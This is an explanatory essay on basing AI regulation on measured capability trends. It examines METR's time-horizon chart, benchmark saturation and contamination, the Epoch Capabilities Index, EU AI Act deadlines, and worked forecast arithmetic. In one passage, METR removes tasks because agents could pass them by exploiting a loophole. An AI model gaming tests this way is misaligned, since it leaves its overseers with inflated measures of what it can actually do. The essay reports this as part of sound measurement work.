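# Using measured trends in AI capability to regulate high-risk uses of AI

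## The proposal and the argument for it

One proposal for regulating high-risk uses of artificial intelligence (AI) is to base the rules on measured trends in what AI systems can do, and on projections of those trends that have held up when tested. A regulator would track some measure of capability, estimate where it will stand when a new rule takes effect, and write the rule for the systems likely to exist by then. The regulator could then act without waiting for accidents to accumulate or relying on a hunch about where the technology is going. The proposal has no settled method or agreed name. It draws on the work of people who test AI models, statisticians who fit curves, forecasters, engineers who model accidents, and lawyers who define when a legal duty begins.

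### Models, compute and benchmarks

The systems in question are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a contract, debug a program and answer a question about chemistry. Developers train a model by running a very large quantity of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, which an algorithm shifts slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. They estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and that the computing for a single run at the frontier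 costs roughly $500 million.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Capability means what a system can do when someone competent prompts and equips it, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The frontier moves quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 among the frontier models of March 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

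Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, consists of original mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians vetted. Its makers keep the problems unpublished so that the answers can't appear in a model's training data. The best systems solved under 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about a quarter the following year. Such scores measure performance on the benchmark precisely, but they are a much less precise guide to performance on other tasks. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application.

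### Measurements, trends, forecasts and scenarios

A measurement is a result from an existing system. In 2025, the best AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer) succeeded in roughly 80% of attempts at software tasks that take a professional about half an hour. A trend is a pattern in a series of such measurements. The length of task that agents could finish at that success rate, which researchers call a time horizon, had doubled about every seven months for six years, or slightly more than tripled each year.

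A trend describes the past, so extending it gives only a conditional projection. Bengio and colleagues project that agents would complete tasks of several days by 2030 if the doubling continued, but this carries no probability. Such projections are also sensitive to small choices. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 and in another that it could grow about 3,000-fold. Fivefold growth a year gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so a difference of two years in the counting is enough to produce the gap.

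A forecast gives a probability or an error range for a future outcome, so people can later score it against what happened. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave even odds that AI models would reach 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. A single miss would not discredit the forecasters, since even-odds forecasts should fail about half the time, but a long run of misses would. Nobody can score a bare trend line this way, because it comes with no claim about how likely the trend is to continue.

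Planners use scenarios to describe possible futures without predicting which will happen. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has four for AI in 2030. In "progress stalls", AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help. In "progress slows", they are useful assistants, and in "progress continues", they handle many month-long professional tasks. In "progress accelerates", they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. The OECD considers all four plausible. A ministry can use the scenarios to check whether its plans would work in each, but not to determine which one to expect.

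### Two meanings of "high-risk"

The phrase "high-risk AI" covers two things. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a high-risk system is one intended for a sensitive setting. The Act's *Annex III* lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Specific entries include software that filters job applications, works out credit scores, serves as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity, or decides which emergency patients to treat first.

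Medical devices that count as high-risk mostly do so under a different rule. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that this rule covers an AI system if it is a product under certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Medical Devices Regulation is one of those laws. Under either rule, the classification depends on the use. A company could build a spam filter and a tool for ranking job applicants on the same model, and only the ranking tool would be high-risk.

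People also call a model high-risk because of what it can do wherever it runs. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous in a student's bedroom as much as in a laboratory. This is no longer a remote worry for developers: several of them released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because their own tests could not rule out that kind of help. The AI Act has a separate term for this, "systemic risk", and ties it to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. (Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for something else, the effects of wide adoption on work and on people's autonomy.)

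A trend in capability is much more useful for assessing the risk from weapons than the risk from hiring. The weapons risk depends largely on the model's capability, though materials and laboratory skill matter as well. In hiring, an employer may do harm with a weak model or a strong one, and much depends on whether the tool treats applicants fairly and whether anyone checks its decisions. Bommasani and colleagues compare the safety of a knife with the safety of a knife on a playground. In that comparison, measured capability describes the knife but not the place where it is used.

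### Why regulators want to look ahead

Rules take years to put into practice. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with every provision due to apply by 2 August 2027. Preparation then fell behind because technical standards and national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems were late, according to the opening recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission now expects the duties for the uses in Annex III to begin on 2 December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force. If the length of tasks that agents can manage kept doubling every seven months, it would increase about fiftyfold over that period.

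The *International AI Safety Report* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change fast, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The 2025 edition of the report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that mitigation might no longer be possible after a sudden leap in capability. The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, but must rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities. A measured trend is attractive here because it is available before the harm occurs.

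David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made the general point in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge concluded that societies should make decisions they can correct, rather than rely on better prediction. They should keep several technical options open, prefer those with low fixed costs, and favour designs whose mistakes are found early and cost little to repair. He also criticised forecasts for creating what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners assumed generous growth in demand, just in case, and built power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew. Projected growth in AI capability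 could fulfil itself in the same way if investors and developers also plan around it.

Others think the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, concedes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but cites decades of fairly successful regulation in spite of it. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. People could understand what exhaust fumes do without foreseeing every later model of car, and regulators did catch up, although millions of dirty cars were on the road before they acted. In aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are rare and hard to predict, engineers built layers of precaution into the machinery and the operating routines. However, catching up late is good enough only where damage builds gradually and people can reverse it. The article also lists risks from "diffuse, expansive,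 and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the kinds that societies have handled badly, and that phrase fairly describes general-purpose AI.

Looking ahead would therefore probably help most where harm could be sudden or permanent and arise in an unfamiliar way, as with weapons or the failure of a power grid. The case is weaker for biased hiring software, because evidence of AI bias already exists and a regulator can act on it without any projection.

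### The call for evidence-based policy

The demand for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy came out of an argument over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. The bill divided AI researchers over which risks mattered most, whether and when they would materialise, and who should deal with them. On 24 September 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, responded with a short joint statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month and asked Li and two others for the study that became the California report.

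The signatories wanted more research on risk, especially marginal risk, meaning the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it, for instance with a search engine. They also wanted more disclosure from developers, work on defences, and efforts to repair the divisions among AI researchers. They called for an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of real-world misuse, to allow more time to respond. They also proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a model reaching a specific capability, to policy responses, because people who disagree about whether a condition will ever arise might still agree on what to do if it does. The statement said there was "no solid evidence" behind the levels of training compute at which existing American and European rules took effect.

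All seventeen published a fuller version in *Science* on 31 July 2025, together with three of the people behind the California report. The *Science* paper asks governments to help produce evidence as well as use it, by giving developers reasons to test models before release, requiring them to publish more about their safety practices, tracking harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who probe models in good faith from legal action. It also warns that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies once exploited uncertainty to stall regulation.

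The proposal to regulate by trends depends on what counts as evidence, which is disputed. The *Science* article observes that health policy generally relies on randomised trials and observational data, whereas economic policy also admits forecasts of the whole economy. A projection of AI capability would therefore be a more familiar kind of evidence in economic policy than in health policy. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues take the broader view and count prediction, modelling and simulation as evidence. They remark that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. But that example rests on settled physics, and no comparable theory connects a benchmark score to harm.

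The blueprint calls for a response once a condition has arisen, and neither the 2024 statement nor its successor proposes basing rules on projections. Regulating by trends would go further by responding to conditions that forecasters expect to arise, which requires a separate argument.

### The argument in five premises

1. Researchers can measure capability on a scale that stays comparable over years.
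2. Forecasters can project the trend, with known error, as far ahead as rule-making needs.
3. Projected capability is informative about risk in a given deployment.
4. Legislators can tie law to such projections.
5. Doing so is better than waiting for observed harm or acting without forecasts.

Suppose a regulator wants rules for AI agents that switch circuits on an electricity grid, and needs three years to bring the rules into force. If this year's test is too easy for next year's models, there is no common scale for comparing the two years' models, and so no trend to extend. Even if there is a trend, the projection is of almost no use to the regulator if the realistic error range in three years' time runs from agents that cannot do the job to agents that outdo the best human operators. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 are about that far apart, and Bengio and colleagues report little agreement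 among experts on which is most likely.

Even a good projection of capability would not resolve the grid operator's main worry, which is how often an agent fails and how badly. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks is impressive in a laboratory but unusable in a control room. A statute also has to specify a threshold and a trigger, which a scientist can avoid doing. The threshold is the level of some measured quantity at which obligations change, and the trigger is the rule that says who must then do what. If the trigger depends on a forecast, a company that dislikes the result can hire a statistician to fit another curve, and a court will have to choose between the two.

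The first four premises need not hold perfectly. How accurate a projection must be depends on lead time, the interval between deciding on a safeguard and having it work. A projection that is reliable for one year but useless after three could support a rule that an agency can put into effect in six months, but not one that a parliament and a standards body would need until 2027 to put in place.

The fifth premise is a comparison, so it could be false even if the other four were true. The regulator might instead require a human operator to confirm every switching action, whatever the agent's measured capability. That rule needs no forecast, and it is close to what Collingridge would have recommended, since the regulator could easily relax it if it proved too strict. But it would give up whatever time and money the agents could have saved in the meantime. A rough forecast might be worth having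 if it showed when that loss had become too large, or when human confirmation had become a formality because the operators could no longer follow what the agents were doing.

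## Measuring capability on a scale that lasts

Premise 1 requires a measure that will mean the same thing in five years as it does now. Raw benchmark scores rarely last that long. When a benchmark is new, most models fail nearly all of it, so the scores don't distinguish weak models from even weaker ones. A few years later, and sometimes much sooner, the best models answer almost everything correctly, which researchers call saturation, and the scores no longer distinguish between them. Scores then level off even if the models are still improving. The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because some of the official answers may be wrong. If 2% are wrong, a perfect model will score 98%.

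When a harder benchmark replaces an old one, its scores can't simply be added to the old trend line. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that benchmark makers often choose tasks because current models fail them. The makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, filtered their questions against the best language models of the day. The first scores on such a test are low by design and don't show how the new test compares with the old one.

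Leaked questions cause another kind of error, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on a benchmark's answers may reproduce them instead of working them out, which raises its score without any gain in capability. Keeping the questions private, as FrontierMath does, helps prevent this, but it also means outsiders can't check the questions for faults.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. To work as an agent, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and lets it run commands. METR, the non-profit in Berkeley, California, where Kwa and colleagues did their work, replaced its test software in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the same tasks under both systems. Under the new one, the length of task that GPT-4o could manage fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78, apparently because the old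 scaffold got slightly better results from them. The differences nearly vanished on a larger set of tasks, so the software was probably a minor source of error. But someone who saw only the GPT-4o figures from the first comparison might have concluded that the model had lost a third of its ability.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by rating each task according to how long it takes a skilled person. This scale has no upper limit, so someone can in principle add longer tasks to it however good models become.

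Their first suite had 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs up to 30 times faster.

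The researchers recruited professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. For 21 tasks without a human time, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

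Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a failure. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to that decline for each agent:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's probability of success, and t is the task's length for a human, in minutes. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely. On the right, log₂(t) is the number of times one minute must double to reach t, so it is 4 for a 16-minute task and 6 for a 64-minute one. A higher α means a more able agent, and a higher β means its odds fall more each time the task doubles in length. A computer searches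 for the α and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable.

At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so α = β · log₂(t), which gives t = 2^(α/β). A hypothetical agent with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 would have a horizon of 2^6, or 64 minutes.

| Human time | log₂(t) | α − β · log₂(t) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.2 | 77% |
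| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −1.2 | 23% |

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. An 80% success rate means 4-to-1 odds, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so this agent's 80% horizon is 2^((3.6 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 13 minutes. That is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A successor with α = 4.2 and the same β would have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, twice this agent's. With β fixed, equal increases in α multiply the horizon by equal factors.

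Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, corrected some common misreadings of time horizons. An agent with a 64-minute horizon fails half its attempts at tasks that take people 64 minutes, so people can't safely hand over every job of under an hour. The horizon also isn't the length of time the agent can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work an agent can take over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

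The researchers plotted each frontier model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Along the best-fitting line, the horizon doubled every 207 days. To find out how much that figure depended on the particular tasks and attempts, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random samples of their data. 95% of the results fell between 166 and 240 days.

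The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model gets a longer horizon, and the line moves up without becoming steeper. If every horizon on the chart were twice its true value, the line would cross a legal threshold one doubling time too early, or about seven months. A regulator could tolerate that error more easily than a wrong slope, which would cause a larger error every year.

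### How new tasks changed the trend

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and altered 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could pass by exploiting a loophole. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because the estimates for earlier models fell and those for later models rose, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

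The models were the same as before, but their horizons appeared to have been growing 4.6-fold a year on the old tasks and 6.9-fold a year on the new ones. Over the three years the grid regulator needs to bring rules into force, the first rate would multiply horizons by about 100 and the second by about 330.

The new doubling time lies just inside the old uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days. This is only weakly reassuring, because METR calculated that range as if it might draw a whole new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the added tasks, and it thinks they probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones and so produce a slightly different trend. Statistics offices have the same difficulty when they revise a price index, but they usually have a written definition of the basket of goods they are trying to represent.

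Old models are also hard to retest. Developers had withdrawn some of them, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the new test software. METR therefore kept its old estimates for those three and combined them with the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before, but the old and new trend lines use the same estimates for the three earliest models. A public body that wanted a lasting scale would have to arrange access to old models, which developers have little commercial reason to keep running. It would also need more testers. METR warns on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure new models late or skip them because it lacks capacity.

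METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26. Results on the long tasks are now the most informative about the best models. Kwa concedes that if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### How far the horizons can be trusted

The chart has been very influential, though it has little data at the top. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", but argues against using it this way. By the spring of 2026 the suite was close to saturation. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra,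 who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the chart might soon be obsolete.

When few tasks are hard enough to make a model fail, the estimate of its time horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed very short tasks that it should have found easy. The formula predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so fitting it to the failures flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and METR has no tasks of more than 30 hours to counteract this. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Using other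 reasonable curves changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, and generally changed other models' horizons by less.

METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are also rough. It estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably in that group only because someone was slow or guessed too high. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

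Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect. Almost half the attempts at the longer tasks in the original study failed, and METR left them out when it calculated task lengths. Kwa's reason is that people often gave up for causes unrelated to the task. But a failure after six hours is also some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger engineers. If it did, long tasks would appear shorter than they are, and the slope of the trend would be wrong.

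Eight attempts at a task also provide less information than they seem to. If the attempts were independent, the formula would predict that an agent passes all eight or fails all eight in about 60% of cases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports an actual figure of 83%, so repeating a task mostly confirms the first result. More precise estimates require more tasks, which are expensive to write and to time.

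METR has checked for contamination by recalculating models' 50% horizons without the 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' horizons moved by no more than 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because it had done far better than its predecessor on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Even so, the drop would be a problem for a regulator if a legal duty began at ten hours, because the model would be above the threshold with the public tasks included and below it without them.

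Keeping tasks private offers only partial protection, because a developer can train a model for a test suite without seeing it. METR has published example tasks, and the kinds of problem they involve are well known. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many exercises and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Any task that a program can mark could serve as such an exercise. Kwa admits that METR would have to write tasks more realistic than the developers' own exercises to avoid overstating the models' abilities at all, and that this is hard.

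He defends the project on the grounds that the chart was built to estimate a rate. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so an error of a factor of two or three in any one horizon has little effect on the slope. The evidence so far mostly supports him over the long run. The chart is less reliable for measuring a particular model's horizon or telling whether progress has sped up in the past year, and a regulator would want to know both.

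### Whether human time measures difficulty

Even a perfectly precise horizon might measure the wrong thing. Its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure, depends on whether the time a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard the task is for an AI system.

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption when they reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could bend to fit the data but never fall. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes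 to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain.

On average, the new curve predicted results better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch distorts the earlier part of the trend more than the latest part. But another flat stretch could appear among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks lasting days or weeks will follow the straight line. If difficulty were flat between a day and a month, a modest improvement in the models would raise horizons sharply and set off a trigger tied to them, even though capability had grown little.

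The time a task takes people can be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens badly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between success rates and pay, even though pay should roughly reflect hours of work. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

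An agent's measured time horizon also depends on which humans do the work. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One could therefore describe the same agent as having a long or short horizon, depending on whether it was replacing a newcomer or someone who knew the code well.

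Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that the trend also holds for less tidy tasks. They scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. That gives limited support for using the slope, because a program could mark even the messy tasks.

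A regulator of high-risk uses therefore can't use the time horizon measured on software tasks. The grid regulator would need tasks from control rooms and measurements of how long people who work there take to do them. It would then have to check whether longer tasks are harder for the agents before fitting a trend to the results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives each model an ability score, the α in the formula, which needs no conversion into minutes. After they stretched and shifted those scores to fit METR's chart, the scores almost coincided with METR's points, matching them more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR may have measured general ability at its tasks quite well, even though the minutes on the axis are not quite right.

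Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives each model a single score instead of measuring capability in minutes. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anson Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates this score from results on many benchmarks. The index uses item-response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The basic idea is that the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty.

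A simplified example shows how this links benchmarks from different years. Suppose an old model scores 50% on benchmark A, and call both its ability and the benchmark's difficulty zero. A newer model scores 88% on A and 27% on a harder benchmark, B. The log-odds of 88% are about 2, so the newer model's ability is 2. The log-odds of 27% are about −1, so B's difficulty is 3, one more than the model's ability. A third model, released long after A was saturated, is tested only on B and scores 73%. The log-odds of 73% are about 1, so its ability is 4. The first and third models are now on the same scale, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. In practice, there are many models and overlapping benchmarks, and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

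The method deals with saturation without needing to time engineers. It can combine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and no single benchmark has to last. But an error in linking two benchmarks can carry over to later estimates. If the second model had seen some of B's questions in training and scored 50%, B would appear to have a difficulty of only 2, and the third model's estimated ability would fall to 3 even though its score had not changed. The error would be smaller if the benchmarks had more models in common.

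The index also has no natural unit. Epoch AI could multiply every score by ten and add a hundred without losing any information. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the price of combining so many benchmarks: an index is harder to interpret than a length of time. A legislator can form some idea of an agent that does half of all one-day programming jobs. A rise of five index points means nothing until someone explains which tasks the higher-scoring model can do and the other can't. (Anthropic uses a version of its own to track the speed of its progress.)

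Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that answering questions about the speed of progress requires an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. He finds no such scale for AI. A few more percentage points on a benchmark could reflect a very large gain in capability or hardly any change. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, the first few successes would be transformative, and a higher success rate after that would matter much less. Lewis says that benchmark scores can still rank models, since a model that scores higher is probably better, but nobody can say how much better.

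If Lewis is right, regulators can still use capability thresholds, but they have weaker grounds for projecting when models will cross them. To apply a threshold, an agency only has to rank models. It can test a model, see that it scores above a reference model that caused concern, and apply the stricter rules. To project when future models will cross the threshold, the agency also has to assume something about how far apart past models are in capability. A straight line on METR's chart and a straight line on an index both rest on such an assumption. These lines may still be useful, since a steady pattern in an imperfect scale may continue. But if Lewis is right, that pattern is the only evidence for them, because there is no theory of what one more unit of capability is.

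### Work that a program can't mark

Both scales lean towards tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a recent acceleration in progress and found one on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those subjects, and reinforcement learning suits them because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way elsewhere.

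METR tried to widen its measurements in an update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that capability kept growing exponentially on some of this work, but that the models were weaker where a task called for judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

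These are only two kinds of task, both chosen for their relevance to AI research, but they expose a difficulty for the method. Human experts have to mark such work, which is slow, and they may disagree about what deserves a pass. How long the longer tasks take humans is also, once again, only estimated. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised how people interpret benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

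The gap matters for the uses listed in the AI Act because weighing an asylum claim or assessing a pupil's essay is closer to judging an argument than to fixing a bug. A regulator who relied on the software trend could easily expect too much of AI systems in those settings and might relax a requirement for human checks too early.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a harsher comparison, using OpenAI's and Google's published estimates of the length of task their models can complete in real work inside the companies. He compared these with the METR-style horizons he inferred for the same models from their index scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from his conversion between scales, and part from real tasks that nobody could have completed, an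 objection he discusses. But METR's results on messy tasks would lead one to expect a gap in that direction.

Naam's other finding would be more serious if it held up. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would imply. METR has always defended its chart by arguing that the slope is sound even where the levels are not, and a slower slope in real work would undermine that defence. Four months at one company is too little data to settle the matter. The same companies could settle it over the next few years by regularly publishing such figures, with enough detail about the tasks for outsiders to tell whether the work had stayed the same.

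## From a trend to a forecast

If we don't know what drives a trend and when it will stop, the main reason to trust a projection of it is that similar projections have come true before. Hours of daylight in Oslo, measured every week from January to May, form a neat rising line. Extending that line to the end of August would give more than 24 hours of daylight a day. An astronomer avoids this mistake because she knows what makes the days longer and when they will stop lengthening.

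People only partly understand the causes of AI progress, and the record of tested projections is short. Forecasters extend a curve fitted to past results, model the inputs that produce capability, or ask people who follow the field for probabilities. Most serious forecasts mix these methods.

### Extending a fitted curve

METR's trend line assumes exponential growth, in which the time horizon multiplies by the same factor in every equal period:

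H = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of days since then, and d is the doubling time in days. Rearranging the formula gives the wait for any target:

t = d · log₂(H/H₀)

METR chose an exponential curve because it fits the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which climbs to infinity by a fixed date. METR rejected the logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens as it approaches a ceiling, because growth had shown no sign of slowing.

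This is a good reason to describe past growth with an exponential, but a weak reason to rule out a ceiling. Suppose horizons can never exceed 100 hours. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at a horizon of five hours it is still 95% of its original value. METR's data are too noisy to show that difference, even though an exponential would eventually pass 100 hours and the logistic curve never would. METR warns that small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

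### When agents might manage a month's work

A common milestone is a horizon of 167 hours (10,020 minutes), about a month of full-time work. In its January 2026 revision, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The milestone is 31.3 times as long, so agents would need about five more doublings to reach it (log₂ 31.3 ≈ 4.97).

The same revision gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. At one doubling every 131 days, 4.97 doublings take 651 days, which gives a forecast of September 2027.

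The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. A work-month is 5.9 doublings from the low end and 3.8 from the high end. The table gives the date for each combination, counting from late November 2025.

| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time | Starting from 170 minutes | Starting from 320 minutes | Starting from 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
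| 2019 | 196 days | January 2029 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | January 2028 | September 2027 | April 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | May 2027 | February 2027 | October 2026 |

The choice of starting year for the fitted line moves the central date by 17 months. The error in the starting horizon moves it by six months if growth is fast and by 13 if growth is slow, because slower growth takes longer to make up each missing doubling. The two errors also tend to shift the date in the same direction. If METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is too high, the fitted line is probably too steep as well, and both errors make the date too early.

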